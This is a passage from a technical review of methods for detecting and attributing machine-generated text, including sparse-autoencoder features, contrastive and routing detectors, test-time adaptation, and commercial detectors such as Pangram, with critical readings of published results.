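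Between 45 and 62 neurons per generator kept a nonzero weight in at least 12 of the 15 runs. A classifier using only those neurons was between 86.5% and 97.2% accurate, compared with 90.5% to 98.8% for one using all 9,216. Yet replacing those neurons' values with averages barely affected the full classifier, lowering its accuracy by at most 0.11 points for five of the generators and by 1.06 points for the sixth, a Cohere model.

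The signal of machine authorship is evidently spread over many neurons that can substitute for one another. If the same is true of misleading features, removing a few coordinates will often leave copies behind, and the classifier will learn to use those instead. This may be one reason so many of the deletions had little effect. A network that learns to separate the two kinds of information during training, as Pu and colleagues' does, may have a better chance of handling the copies.

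Blicharz and Grunwald also tested transfer by leaving out one family of generators at a time, choosing neurons using the others, and testing on the omitted family.

| Unseen family | Accuracy, all 9,216 neurons | Accuracy, selected neurons | AUROC, all | AUROC, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | 88.6% | 76.3% | 0.946 | 0.863 |
| GPT | 98.2% | 88.8% | 0.993 | 0.953 |
| LLaMA | 99.7% | 93.7% | 0.999 | 0.986 |
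| Mistral | 96.6% | 85.6% | 0.982 | 0.925 |
| MPT | 99.1% | 85.7% | 0.995 | 0.926 |

They emphasize that about 100 neurons keep 86% to 94% of the full accuracy. But random guessing would score 50% on a balanced test set, and the neurons keep only 68% to 88% of the accuracy above that level. Restricting the embedding also made transfer worse for every family, which matters more to a developer. They selected the neurons for usefulness on the training generators, not for transfer, so this result doesn't refute Kuznetsov and colleagues, but it does show that a smaller embedding isn't automatically more robust.

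The selected neurons also differed a lot between generators. Models trained to follow instructions shared some neurons with one another, as did the two models without such training, GPT-2 and MPT, but the two groups had almost no overlap. Neurons selected for one group may therefore work poorly for the other.

### Sparse features

Deleting single coordinates is crude because each one usually mixes several properties. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that expresses an embedding as a combination of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Ideally, each direction represents one recognizable property, so a person can inspect it before deciding whether to keep it.

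Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied published sparse autoencoders to Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model. They trained decision trees on the resulting features, using COLING, a dataset from a 2025 competition. These trees did better than trees trained on Gemma's raw activations, on both familiar and new test texts. However, the researchers summed the sparse features over all tokens but averaged the raw activations, so only the sparse features gave the trees information about text length.

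Some features worked across many genres and generators, including one linked to needlessly complex writing and another to assertive claims. Even these fell below chance on text from older models such as Flan and T0. Others, such as a feature for speculative links in Reddit posts, were useful in only one genre.

In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) compared such features with full fine-tuning of the same Gemma model. The table shows AUROC scores for detectors that were all trained on the COLING data, which cover 41 generators.

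| Detector | COLING, familiar texts | COLING, new test texts | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Gemma | 0.998 | 0.856 | 0.936 |
| Sparse features of fine-tuned Gemma | 0.995 | 0.831 | 0.917 |
| Sparse features of original Gemma | 0.971 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
| The same, autoencoders adjusted to COLING | 0.978 | 0.959 | 0.953 |

On the new COLING texts, fine-tuned Gemma caught 53% of machine texts at a false-positive rate of 5%. A logistic regression on the sparse features of the original model caught 82%, and adjusting the autoencoders raised this to 89%.

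In the second row, sparse features from the fine-tuned model did not improve transfer, so most of this gain probably came from leaving Gemma unchanged rather than from the features. A logistic regression on the original model's raw activations would have settled the question, but the comparison does not include one.

Dugan and colleagues also had a language model describe each feature, and kept only those whose descriptions accurately predicted when the feature was active. With adjusted autoencoders, this hardly changed the AUROC on the new COLING texts (0.953). Without the adjustment, the AUROC fell from 0.942 to 0.882. Inspecting the descriptions is worthwhile because many of the features that most influenced the unadjusted detector were about HTML code and software licences, which indicate where a text came from but have no obvious connection with who wrote it.

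## Detectors that keep information about the generator

EAGLE and the residual-subspace methods both remove information from the embedding, and some of it may be useful. New language models often resemble older ones, so a detector that has learned the features of each older generator's text might recognize a new generator's text by the resemblance. Several detectors therefore learn to tell generators apart, the opposite of what EAGLE does.

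Most detectors that keep information about the generator are very good at identifying generators they saw in training. There is less evidence that this helps them separate human from machine text when the generator is new, and in some of the fairest comparisons a detector trained without generator labels does just as well.

### Pairs of texts by the same author

ConDA's contrastive loss is self-supervised, so a text's only match is its own altered copy. In supervised contrastive learning, two texts match if they have the same author, and each generator counts as an author. Training pulls two GPT-3 articles together even if they cover different subjects, and pushes a GPT-3 article away from a GROVER article. The encoder can only do this by finding something that GPT-3's articles have in common, ideally their style, though on TuringBench it could also be their length.

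An encoder trained this way can label a new text without a classifier head. The program stores the embeddings of the labelled training texts, finds the $k$ stored texts most similar to the new one, and takes a vote among their labels. If $k$ is 10 and the nearest neighbours are five GPT-3 texts, three GPT-2 texts and two human ones, the vote is eight to two for machine. *Latent Trajectory Discrimination for AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) notes that this rule suits contrastive training, which groups texts of the same class closely together. The rule also allows for many different machine styles, since a new generator's texts only have to be close to those of one known generator. But training doesn't ensure this, and texts from a generator with a more human style could be closer to the human texts.

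Contra-BERT, the detector in *Whodunit?*, keeps the usual classifier head and adds a supervised contrastive loss to the cross-entropy. On TuringBench's attribution task, with 20 possible authors, this raised BERT's accuracy from 79.5% to 80.6% and DeBERTa's from 82.0% to 82.5%. Uchendu and colleagues had already reported 80.8% for an ordinary BERT, so these gains are smaller than the gap between the two groups' BERT baselines. The loss helped more with human authors, raising BERT's accuracy on posts by 50 bloggers from 55.2% to 62.0%. All the authors in these tests also appeared in training, so the tests don't measure performance on new generators.

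### WhosAI and the number of authors

WhosAI, from *Is Contrasting All You Need?*, trains BERT on triplets. Each triplet has an anchor text $a$, a text $p$ by the same author and a text $n$ by a different one. With $d$ for cosine distance, the loss is

$$\max\left(d(a,p)-d(a,n)+m,\ 0\right)$$

The margin $m$ is how much farther away the other author's text has to be than the same author's text. If the same author's text is at distance 0.30, the other author's is at 0.35, and the margin is 0.1, the loss is 0.05. It falls to 0 once the other author's text reaches 0.40. The margin grows during training to make the task harder. To label a new text, WhosAI averages each author's training embeddings into a centroid and picks the author whose centroid is nearest.

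WhosAI scored an F1 of 0.999 on TuringBench's pooled detection test after training on all 19 generators. Every version, including the simplest, scored at least 0.996, so the test was too easy to show whether any part of the design helped.

For attribution, the paper compares WhosAI's F1 of 0.990 with 0.811 for RoBERTa, the best entry on the TuringBench leaderboard. But WhosAI's 0.990 was for 11 of the 20 authors, because only the largest model from each family was kept. With all 20, its F1 was between 0.76 and 0.78, below RoBERTa's.

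WhosAI lost accuracy because it could not distinguish between models of different sizes from the same family. The centroids of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL, for example, had a cosine similarity of 1. This is encouraging for detection, because a detector trained on one size of a model may not need examples of the others.

### DeTeCtive's family tree

In *DeTeCtive*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) designed the loss to reflect how models are related. They argue that a single "machine" class ignores real differences in style, and that models from the same company resemble each other because they share designs and training data. The loss therefore trains the encoder to place a machine text closest to texts by the same model, then to those by the same company's other models, then to other machine texts, and farthest from human texts.

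One loss term enforces each step. For a text $q$, with a set $K^+$ of texts that should be close and a set $K^-$ that should be farther away, the term is

$$L_q=-\log\frac{\exp\left(\bar{s}/t\right)}{\exp\left(\bar{s}/t\right)+\sum_{k\in K^-}\exp\left(s(q,k)/t\right)}$$

Here $\bar{s}$ is the average similarity between $q$ and the texts in $K^+$, and $t$ is the temperature, as in ConDA. Suppose $q$ is by davinci-003, an OpenAI model, and the batch contains four other texts. Their similarities to $q$ are 0.8 for another davinci-003 text, 0.6 for a ChatGPT text, 0.3 for a LLaMA text and 0.5 for a human one. The table below gives the three terms at a temperature of 0.5. The last column shows the loss if the similarity to the human text falls to 0.3.

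| Term | Should be close | Should be farther away | Loss | Loss with the human text at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | davinci-003 | ChatGPT, LLaMA, human | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Same company | ChatGPT | LLaMA, human | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Any machine | LLaMA | human | 0.91 | 0.69 |

Moving the human text away lowers all three terms, because it is in the "farther away" set in each. Moving the LLaMA text closer would lower the last term but raise the other two. The loss therefore separates human from machine text most strongly, while still keeping the generators apart. A human text has only one term, which pulls it towards other human texts, so Guo and colleagues give that term triple weight. They also add an ordinary human-or-machine classifier during training, but label new texts by their nearest neighbours.

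On MAGE, DeTeCtive's average recall (the same as balanced accuracy) was 5.58 points above the best earlier result for new generators and 14.20 points above it for new genres. If the earlier detector was MAGE's own Longformer, which had a balanced accuracy of 68.4% on new genres, DeTeCtive reached about 82.6%. That is hardly more than the 81.8% Longformer reached after its threshold was corrected, so DeTeCtive's neighbour vote may simply have placed the decision boundary better.

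DeTeCtive can also adapt without retraining. Guo and colleagues encoded some texts from the new domain and added them to the database, which raised average recall by another 0.84 points on new generators and 7.03 points on new genres. The developer still needs labelled texts from the target domain, because DeTeCtive uses the labels of stored texts to classify new ones.

A small comparison casts doubt on the value of generator labels. *MD-ProTector* (2026) describes a detector that represents each class by several learned reference points, called prototypes, and does not use generator labels. On MAGE, this detector had an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.976 for SAMP, a prototype detector that does use them. When each caught 95% of machine texts, its false-positive rate was 5.0%, against 9.5% for SAMP. The SAMP version was a reimplementation, and each detector had only one training run, so the result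 needs replication.

*FAID* (2025) adds a class for texts that people and language models wrote together, which DeTeCtive must classify as either human or machine. Encoders trained to distinguish the styles of human authors can also detect machine text from a few examples, according to *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion* (2026), but most of them require training texts labeled by author.

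### OpenTuringBench and its missing human essays

*OpenTuringBench* updates TuringBench with newer generators and tests contrastive detectors under more kinds of shift. Its human texts are 41,426 HuffPost articles from 2012 to 2022. Seven open models, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, generated articles from the same headlines. Like WhosAI, its detector, OTBDetector, uses triplets and centroids, but it has a Longformer encoder that can process whole articles.

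Other tests use text generated at a higher temperature (which makes word choice more random), text from larger versions of two models, articles that a model rewrote, and human articles that a model revised or continued. Two more tests cover a generator absent from training (Yi-1.5-9B-Chat) and a new genre (student-style essays).

On the unseen generator, OTBDetector had an F1 of 0.999, as did a fine-tuned DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) with an ordinary classifier head. DeTeCtive scored 0.998. These scores are too close to the maximum to show an advantage for any method, and one new generator in the same genre is a weak test.

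The essay test contains 6,573 machine essays and no human ones, so a detector cannot produce a false positive and high precision is guaranteed. All 12 detectors had a precision of 0.999, but this doesn't show that the test is also easy. The only informative result is the share of essays flagged, and a detector can maximize that by flagging everything. The table compares the essay results with precision on the Yi test, where humans wrote about half the texts.

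| Detector | Essays flagged | Precision on the Yi test | F1 for naming the essay's generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (GPT-2's average uncertainty) | 99.9% | 0.516 | 0.11 |
| DistilBERT | 97.6% | 0.999 | 0.30 |
| OTBDetector | 96.3% | 0.999 | 0.51 |
| DeTeCtive | 89.8% | 0.998 | 0.46 |

The entropy detector is nearly perfect on the essay test, but that test cannot reveal whether the detector wrongly flags human essays. It would probably flag most of them, because its precision of 0.516 on the Yi test means it must have flagged about nine in ten human articles there. MAGE's Longformer likewise flagged most human texts from new genres.

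The last column does show a benefit of contrastive training. OTBDetector and DeTeCtive identified the right generator more often than DistilBERT did, although all three had an F1 of at least 0.99 on familiar news. The traits that identify a generator's text evidently depend a lot on what it is writing.

The fine-tuned detectors missed most texts of mixed authorship. DistilBERT flagged 12.7% of the human articles that a model had revised, and DeTeCtive flagged 13.9%. Fast-DetectGPT did much better, with an F1 of 0.71 on revised articles and 0.92 on continued ones. The benchmark labels both kinds of text as machine-generated, but much of the wording may still be human, so it isn't clear that a detector should flag them.

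### Naming the generator by likelihood

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, found a much better way to identify the generator of text in new genres. Their method, ATLAS, teaches a language model to imitate each family of generators separately, instead of training a classifier to find differences between generators. It then attributes a text to the family whose imitation predicts it best. The imitations share one frozen model, Qwen2.5-7B, and each adds a small set of trained weights.

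Averaging token log probabilities would let one unusual token decide the result. Suppose three tokens have log probabilities of −1, −1 and −9 under family A, and −2 each under family B. The averages are −3.67 and −2, so B wins, even though A predicts two of the three tokens better. ATLAS instead divides each family's probability for a token by the other family's and caps the ratio at 1. A then scores 1, 1 and 0.001, for an average of 0.67, while B scores 0.37, 0.37 and 1, for an average of 0.58, so A wins.

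On OpenTuringBench's out-of-domain test, ATLAS identified the correct generator 95.7% of the time, compared with 47.9% for OTBDetector, 56.6% for DeTeCtive and 62.2% for the best of the other existing methods. Some of the gap may come from size, because ATLAS's underlying model is far larger than OTBDetector's encoder, and Ko and colleagues found that larger versions of that model generally did better under distribution shift.

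The MAABench benchmark contains text from four versions each of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama. The detectors were trained on the oldest version of each. All texts have 90 to 220 words, which limits the use of length as a cue. The table compares how well the detectors identify the model family with how well they separate human from machine text. The genre tests change the system prompt as well as the genre.

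| Change from training | Family named correctly: DeTeCtive | Family named correctly: ATLAS | Human or machine, AUROC: DeTeCtive | Human or machine, AUROC: ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 99.7% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| New genres | 94.7% | 98.0% | 0.986 | 1.000 |
| New versions | 70.6% | 84.3% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Both | 63.3% | 74.3% | 0.980 | 0.998 |

On texts from new versions of the generators, DeTeCtive assigned nearly three in ten to the wrong family but still ranked almost every machine text above the human ones. Detection therefore seems to rely on traits that the families share, or at least on traits that persist when a family's style changes.

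The comparison does not show whether learning about generators made these detectors robust, because it includes no detector trained on the same texts with only human and machine labels. Such a detector might have done just as well. The task was not trivial, since Binoculars had an AUROC of only 0.71 on the familiar texts and 0.58 when both the genre and the version changed. However, new versions of five known families are an easier test than a new family.

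Still, some new families may closely resemble existing ones. Developers sometimes train a model on another model's output, a process called distillation. Ko and colleagues tested ATLAS on six models with known teachers, and it assigned most of each model's texts to the correct teacher's family. It also assigned 85% of Kimi-K2.6's texts to Claude and 91% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's to GPT, though neither model has a publicly established teacher. A resemblance does not prove distillation, but the cause hardly matters for detection, because a detector trained on text from Claude and GPT may already have learned much of what it needs to recognize these models.

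### One branch for authorship and one for the generator

Pu and colleagues try to store the generator's traits separately from the evidence of machine authorship, instead of erasing them. They feed BERT's embedding into two small networks, or branches. One learns to distinguish human from machine text, and the other learns to identify the generator. If the second branch captures the features specific to each generator, the first should be left with the features that machine texts share.

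Training has to stop each branch from copying what belongs in the other, and the method does this in three ways:

- An information bottleneck limits how much each branch can store. The branch turns each entry of its output into a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and training uses random draws from that curve. With a standard bell curve as the reference, each entry costs $\tfrac12(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2)$. An entry that ignores the text can keep $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$ at no cost, while one with $\mu=2$ and $\sigma=0.5$ costs 2.32. The network should therefore only store what improves its predictions.
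- Feature mixing takes the authorship vector of one text and shifts its mean and spread towards those of another text's generator vector. The classifier still has to give the original label, so it learns not to depend on those properties.
- In the last stage, gradient reversal trains the authorship branch to mislead the generator classifier, and the generator branch to mislead the human-or-machine classifier.

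Because both classifiers stay frozen in the last stage, the branches only need to produce outputs that these two classifiers misclassify. This is easier than removing the information altogether, and a newly trained classifier might still recover it.

Pu and colleagues tested the method on 20 MAGE generators from seven families, leaving out one family at a time. PECOLA and SCRN are earlier detectors that add noise or regularization to make training more stable. The table gives accuracy (%).

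| Unseen family | Fast-DetectGPT | BERT | PECOLA | SCRN | Two branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 | 57.3 | 60.9 | 65.1 | 59.6 | 68.9 |
| GPT | 70.0 | 78.6 | 81.1 | 69.0 | 82.7 |
| LLaMA | 73.4 | 83.1 | 84.6 | 75.0 | 88.0 |
| OPT | 74.6 | 82.1 | 83.5 | 81.3 | 89.1 |
| GLM | 69.9 | 92.4 | 78.3 | 71.8 | 94.1 |
| BigScience | 79.3 | 96.4 | 87.6 | 87.8 | 96.7 |
| EleutherAI | 77.0 | 96.7 | 83.9 | 90.6 | 97.2 |
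| Mean | 71.6 | 84.3 | 80.6 | 76.4 | 88.1 |

The two-branch detector is the most accurate on every family, and its accuracy is on average 3.8 points higher than plain BERT's. The gain is largest on FLAN-T5 (8.0 points) and OPT (7.0), and is under one point on BigScience and EleutherAI, where BERT already does well.

The abstract reports an accuracy gain of up to 24.2%, which is the difference between the method's 94.1% and Fast-DetectGPT's 69.9% on GLM. The gain over plain BERT on GLM is 1.7 points. The largest F1 gain, also on GLM, is 26.2 points over SCRN, compared with 1.1 points over BERT.

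Plain BERT is a strong baseline despite its age. It beat SCRN on all seven families, and it beat PECOLA on three of them by 9 to 14 points. PECOLA did slightly better on the other four, where BERT scored lowest. A new method that reports gains only over PECOLA and SCRN might therefore be no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

Pu and colleagues also added the parts of their method one at a time, again measuring accuracy on two unseen families.

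| Version | FLAN-T5 | OPT |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 60.9 | 82.1 |
| With two branches | 62.0 | 83.7 |
| With the bottleneck | 65.2 | 87.1 |
| With feature mixing | 66.8 | 88.3 |
| With the final stage | 68.9 | 89.1 |

The bottleneck produced the largest individual gains, 3.2 and 3.4 points, while the separate generator branch on its own added only 1.1 and 1.6. A bottleneck doesn't need generator labels, so a developer could add one to an ordinary BERT detector. This might recover much of the improvement, but the experiment didn't test it.

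On text from more recent models, the two-branch detector still beat BERT by 5 to 9 points but was not accurate enough to be useful. Its accuracy was 61.8% on GPT-4, 68.7% on GPT-5, 57.1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 71.0% on DeepSeek-R1. The GPT-4 texts come from MAGE's new genres, so the topic changed along with the generator. The two-branch detector may also have the threshold problem that MAGE's Longformer had on such texts, but accuracy alone isn't enough to tell.

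### An expert for each genre

Two other detectors apply the same idea to topic shift. They keep what is specific to each genre by training a separate detector, called an expert, for each genre. A router then weights the experts' outputs for each new text.

Tripathi and colleagues call their version DoGEN. They fine-tuned ten copies of Qwen1.5-1.8B as experts, each on one of MAGE's ten genres, and an eleventh as the router, which estimates the probability that a text belongs to each genre. DoGEN uses the experts for the two most probable genres and weights their scores by those probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1. If the router assigns 0.6 to Reddit answers and 0.2 to Wikipedia, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and expert scores of 0.9 and 0.5 combine to 0.8.

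The table compares the AUROC scores of DoGEN, single models trained on all ten genres, and two other ways of combining experts. The means over separate genres are calculated from the published results.

| Detector | RAID, all texts | RAID, recipes | RAID, mean of the other seven genres | MAGE, mean of four new genres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, 1.8 billion parameters | 0.933 | 0.843 | 0.934 | 0.710 |
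| One model, 32 billion parameters | 0.947 | 0.966 | 0.949 | 0.922 |
| Ten experts with equal votes | 0.927 | 0.837 | 0.963 | 0.655 |
| Experts and router trained together | 0.957 | 0.875 | 0.964 | 0.751 |
| DoGEN | 0.958 | 0.981 | 0.959 | 0.722 |

On RAID as a whole, DoGEN beats the single small model by 2.5 points and the 32-billion-parameter model by 1.1. Much of its success comes from the recipe genre. On the other seven genres, giving all ten experts an equal vote works slightly better than using the router. Training the router and experts together, without assigning each expert a genre, gives almost the same overall score as DoGEN.

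RAID also shares sources such as Reddit, Wikipedia and news sites with MAGE, so it is not entirely new to these detectors. On the four genres that MAGE reserves for testing, DoGEN is hardly better than the single small model and far behind the large one. Its worst AUROC is 0.456, on dialogues, which is below chance. Tripathi and colleagues partly blame the test, in which human texts paraphrased by GPT-3.5 are labelled as machine-generated. But the large model scored at least 0.90 on all four genres with the same labels.

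### Routing by results

*DEER* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five detectors, each trained on one genre, on texts from genres that none of them had seen. When only some of the detectors classified a text correctly, the one trained on the most similar genre was often wrong, so choosing experts by genre does not always select the most useful one.

DEER trains its router to choose the experts that best classify each text. The experts are small networks on top of a single RoBERTa encoder. Some learn from one genre only, while shared experts learn from all of them. For each training text, the router chooses one of several pathways, each combining one genre's experts with the shared ones. The router's reward is the probability that the pathway assigns to the correct label minus the probability it assigns to the wrong one.

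Suppose three pathways give a machine text probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 of being machine-generated. Their rewards are 0.8, 0.2 and −0.4, with an average of 0.2. DEER subtracts the average, leaving 0.6, 0 and −0.6, so training makes the router more likely to choose the first pathway for similar texts and less likely to choose the third. This is an unusually easy case of reinforcement learning because DEER computes the reward of every pathway each time, so training needs no exploration to identify which ones work.

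Ma and colleagues trained DEER on five MAGE genres and tested it on the other five. Its average F1 was 2.92 points higher than the strongest baseline's, and its accuracy was 2.26 points higher. On five-sentence stories, however, Fast-DetectGPT, which requires no training, had the best accuracy of any detector, at 66.6%.

Their tests of simpler versions help to show where the gain comes from. The table gives the F1 averaged over the five new genres.

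| Version | Mean F1 |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa without experts | 79.9 |
| Shared experts only | 83.5 |
| Genre experts only | 83.8 |
| Both kinds, pathway chosen by a genre classifier | 84.1 |
| Both kinds, pathway chosen at random | 84.2 |
| Both kinds in training, shared experts averaged equally in use | 85.1 |
| DEER | 85.7 |

Choosing a pathway at random beats plain RoBERTa by 4.4 points, and learned routing adds another 1.5. Routing by genre is no better than random, which supports Ma and colleagues' criticism of it. Averaging the shared experts comes within 0.6 points of DEER. Most of the improvement therefore comes from training shared and genre-specific experts side by side, and a developer could probably leave out the reinforcement learning and lose little performance.

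Separate experts also reduce the training needed to add a genre. Ma and colleagues trained one new expert, updated the shared ones and left the rest unchanged. This took 189 seconds and involved 13 million parameters, compared with 320 seconds and 125 million parameters for retraining all of RoBERTa. Retraining RoBERTa on the new genre also made it worse on the old ones, while DEER's performance on them stayed stable. As with DeTeCtive's database, though, someone first has to collect labelled texts from the new genre.

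## Adapting to the texts being judged

DeTeCtive and DEER can adapt to a new genre easily, but someone has to label texts from it first. Test-time adaptation needs no labels because it retrains the detector on the unlabelled texts that users submit. Ren and colleagues tried this on machine-generated text and believe they were the first to do so. It worked very well when only the generator changed and fairly well when human writing drifted over the years, but it often failed on a new genre.

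These methods are based on the premise that new generators keep appearing and human writing keeps changing, while reliable labels arrive late or never. But machine texts in one batch resemble each other because many people use the same few models. A program can therefore learn a new generator's style without labels if that style appears in much of the batch and hardly ever in known human writing.

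The idea of judging texts together is older. *Unsupervised and Distributional Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2021) takes a set of documents, many of them suspected to be machine-generated, and looks at how often longer word sequences repeat. That approach depends on one trait chosen in advance, which text from newer generators may lack, whereas Ren and colleagues' method learns the traits from the batch itself.

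### Positive-unlabelled learning, step by step

Positive-unlabelled learning trains a classifier on examples of one class and an unlabelled mixed set. Here the known class is human text and the mixed set is the batch. Ren and colleagues use Transform-Estimate-Discard, a procedure that Saurabh Garg and others published in 2021.

Suppose a journal receives 100 abstracts. People wrote 40 of them and a new language model wrote 60, but the editors don't know that. They do have a large collection of abstracts that people certainly wrote.

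1. Train a classifier to separate the known human abstracts from the batch, as if a machine had written all 100. Forty of these labels are wrong. But the 40 human texts look like the known human ones, so the classifier tends to give them higher "human" scores than the other 60.
2. Estimate the class share. Suppose 80% of the known human abstracts held out from training score above some high cutoff, and 32 of the 100 batch texts do too. If no machine text scores that high, those 32 are 80% of the batch's human texts, so the batch contains 32/0.8 = 40 of them.
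3. Set aside the 40 most human-looking texts in the batch. Perhaps 35 of them really are human and 5 are not.
4. Retrain the classifier to separate the known human abstracts from the remaining 60 texts. Only 5 of those 60 now have the wrong label, compared with 40 of 100 at the start.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the new scores.

The estimate in step 2 assumes that no machine text scores above the cutoff. If 8 machine texts also did, the count would be 40 and the estimate 50 human texts, so the procedure would set aside at least 10 machine texts as human. Machine texts above the cutoff can only raise the estimate, so the procedure looks for the cutoff that gives the lowest estimate, with an allowance for chance.

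Ren and colleagues also prove that the approach works in an ideal case. Let $H(S)$ and $G(S)$ be the shares of human and machine texts that a detector labels as human, and let $\lambda_H$ and $\lambda_G$ be the shares of each kind in the batch. The detector labels this fraction of the batch as human:

$$U(S)=\lambda_H H(S)+\lambda_G G(S)$$

Among the detectors that pass every known human text, we choose the one that passes the smallest share of the batch. The first term is then fixed at $\lambda_H$, which is 0.4 in the example, so $U(S)$ is lowest when $G(S)$ is 0 and the detector flags every machine text.

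The proof assumes that some detector in the set can separate the two classes perfectly, and that the human texts in the batch follow the same distribution as the known human texts. The second assumption matters most in practice. It is reasonable when only the generator has changed, but false when the genre has changed.

A second version of the method, which Ren and colleagues call PNU (positive, negative and unlabelled), adds labelled text from an older generator. They call the simpler version PU. Both versions estimate the share of machine text in the batch, which ConDA's alignment does not do.

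### A limit that no detector can beat

No adaptation method can separate texts that have the same distribution. The total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is the largest difference $H(S)-G(S)$ over all possible sets of texts $S$. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. A detector that labels the texts in $S$ as human has a balanced accuracy of

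$$\tfrac12H(S)+\tfrac12\left(1-G(S)\right)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\left(H(S)-G(S)\right)\le\frac{1+\mathrm{TV}}{2}$$

At a TV of 0.2, the best possible detector is therefore right 60% of the time. It might label 60% of human texts and 40% of machine texts as human.

This limit applies to judging a single text, and several texts by the same author contain more evidence. If an editor knows that 25 independent texts are either all human-written or all machine-written, a majority vote of the same weak detector's verdicts would be right about 85% of the time. Longer texts help for a similar reason. Ren and colleagues mostly judged single sentences of about 23 to 31 words, so their accuracy figures are probably lower than the same detectors could reach on whole abstracts.

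Nobody knows the total variation distance between human text and the output of current models. Ren and colleagues leave open whether it will shrink towards 0 as models improve and as people pick up writing habits from machine text.

### New generators

Ren and colleagues used arXiv abstracts from 2020 for their main test of generator shift. Five models each summarized 2,500 abstracts, wrote new ones from the summaries and checked the grammar. The detectors were DistilBERT models trained on sentences.

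When the training and test text came from the same generator, these detectors almost always caught at least 89% of machine sentences. But a detector trained on text from Llama 3.3 caught only 55% of the sentences by gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. Sentence length can't explain the drop, because the two models' sentences average 26.5 and 26.2 words. Adaptation with unlabelled text from the new generator brought detection rates close to, or above, those of a detector trained on labelled text from that generator.

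Judging by the published proportions, PU used only about 310 known human abstracts, plus an unlabelled set drawn from about 940 more abstracts and their machine versions. Half of the unlabelled sentences were machine-written. These texts came from the same distribution as the test texts but were separate from them, so the experiment didn't test training a detector on the same texts it judges.

The results on RAID are more detailed. Ren and colleagues trained each detector on text from one of four generators and tested it on text from the other three. The table averages the published scores over the 12 combinations in which the training and test generators differed.

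| Measure | Ordinary detector | PU adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Machine texts caught | 68% | 98% |
| Human texts passed | 92% | 92% |
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.99 |

The adapted detector caught many more machine texts without flagging more human ones. Its AUROC also rose, so the improvement came from better features and not just a better threshold. When the generator had not changed, adaptation made little difference and sometimes lowered performance by a few points.

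Ordinary detectors transferred better between similar generators. For each pair of models in the main test, Ren and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the two models' sentences apart. The more mistakes it made, the better the detectors transferred between them. The correlation was 0.755, but over only ten pairs. GPT 5.5 was a partial exception. Its sentences overlapped with those of Gemini 3 Pro and Llama in a two-dimensional plot, but detectors trained on its text did poorly on text from other models.

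These tests favor the method, since the machine text in most batches came from one generator and one prompt. A university's batch would contain essays from many models, written with different prompts and heavily edited by people. Adaptation still did relatively well on a mixture of five Gemini models, but those resemble each other more than most models do.

Zero-shot detection was not a substitute for adaptation. Fast-DetectGPT reliably recognized whole abstracts by some models, such as Llama 3.3, but it did worse than chance on those by GPT 5.5, with an AUROC below 0.5.

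### A commercial detector after a new release

Commercial detectors train on far more text, but they can also fail on a new model. Shortly after OpenAI released GPT 5.4 on March 5, 2026, Ren and colleagues had it rewrite 100 human abstracts and tested the rewrites on Pangram, a leading detector. Pangram flagged 34% of the rewrites as fully or partly machine-written. It classified all the human abstracts correctly and was nearly perfect on text from older generators.

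The company's own test gave a very different figure. In *Does Pangram work on GPT-5.4?*, Masrour (2026) reported that Pangram flagged 1,135 of 1,141 GPT 5.4 texts (99.5%) without having been trained on that model. The gap is too large to be due to chance. Ren and colleagues suggest that their abstracts may have been shorter, or that their prompt and subject matter were unusual for Pangram. Masrour's samples covered many uses, and the ten he tested by hand included stories, essays and emails. Both results could be right. If so, Pangram had trouble with the new generator mainly on a particular kind of text.

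On May 13, Pangram (2026) acknowledged that its detector had recently been misclassifying some text from the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human, and released version 3.3 to correct this. Ren and colleagues then found that the new version detected the GPT 5.4 abstracts much better. In June, the research group Epoch AI tested the updated detector on 297 passages that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had written from short, plain prompts. It flagged all of them and none of 495 human passages.

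Retraining on labelled text works, but here the update came almost ten weeks after the model. Adapting with unlabelled text would be most useful during that gap, especially for developers who can't collect data as quickly as a company can.

Pangram has since replaced this version. In *Pangram 4 Technical Report*, Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues (2026) report a false-positive rate of 0.0041%, a miss rate of 0.34% and an AUROC of 0.9916, and say that the new detector generalizes better. Error rates that low at a single threshold imply an AUROC of at least 0.996, so the three numbers cannot all describe one score on one test set and may come from different tests.

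### Drift in human writing

Verified human text from after 2022 is scarce, so it is hard to measure how much human writing has changed since then.

Ren and colleagues avoided this problem by pretending that language models had spread in 2010. They trained an ordinary detector on human abstracts from that year and tested it on abstracts up to 2020, which people certainly wrote. They also gave the adapted detectors an unlabelled mixture of human and machine text from the test year.

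This experiment swapped the classes. The known class was machine text, which a developer can always generate, and the procedure had to find the human texts in the batch. PNU also used labelled human abstracts from 2010.

| Detector | Human sentences recognized, 2010 | Human sentences recognized, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, trained on 2010 | 85.9% | 73.4% |
| PU adaptation | 90.2% | 89.8% |
| PNU adaptation | 91.1% | 85.9% |

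The ordinary detector's false-positive rate nearly doubled, from 14.1% to 26.6%, while the PU detector's barely changed. PNU performed somewhat worse, perhaps because its labelled human texts became outdated.

Part of the drift may come from changes in arXiv's mix of subjects over the decade, with many more papers on machine learning by 2020. Sentence length probably contributed little, since the average in human-written text rose only from 22.9 to 23.5 words.

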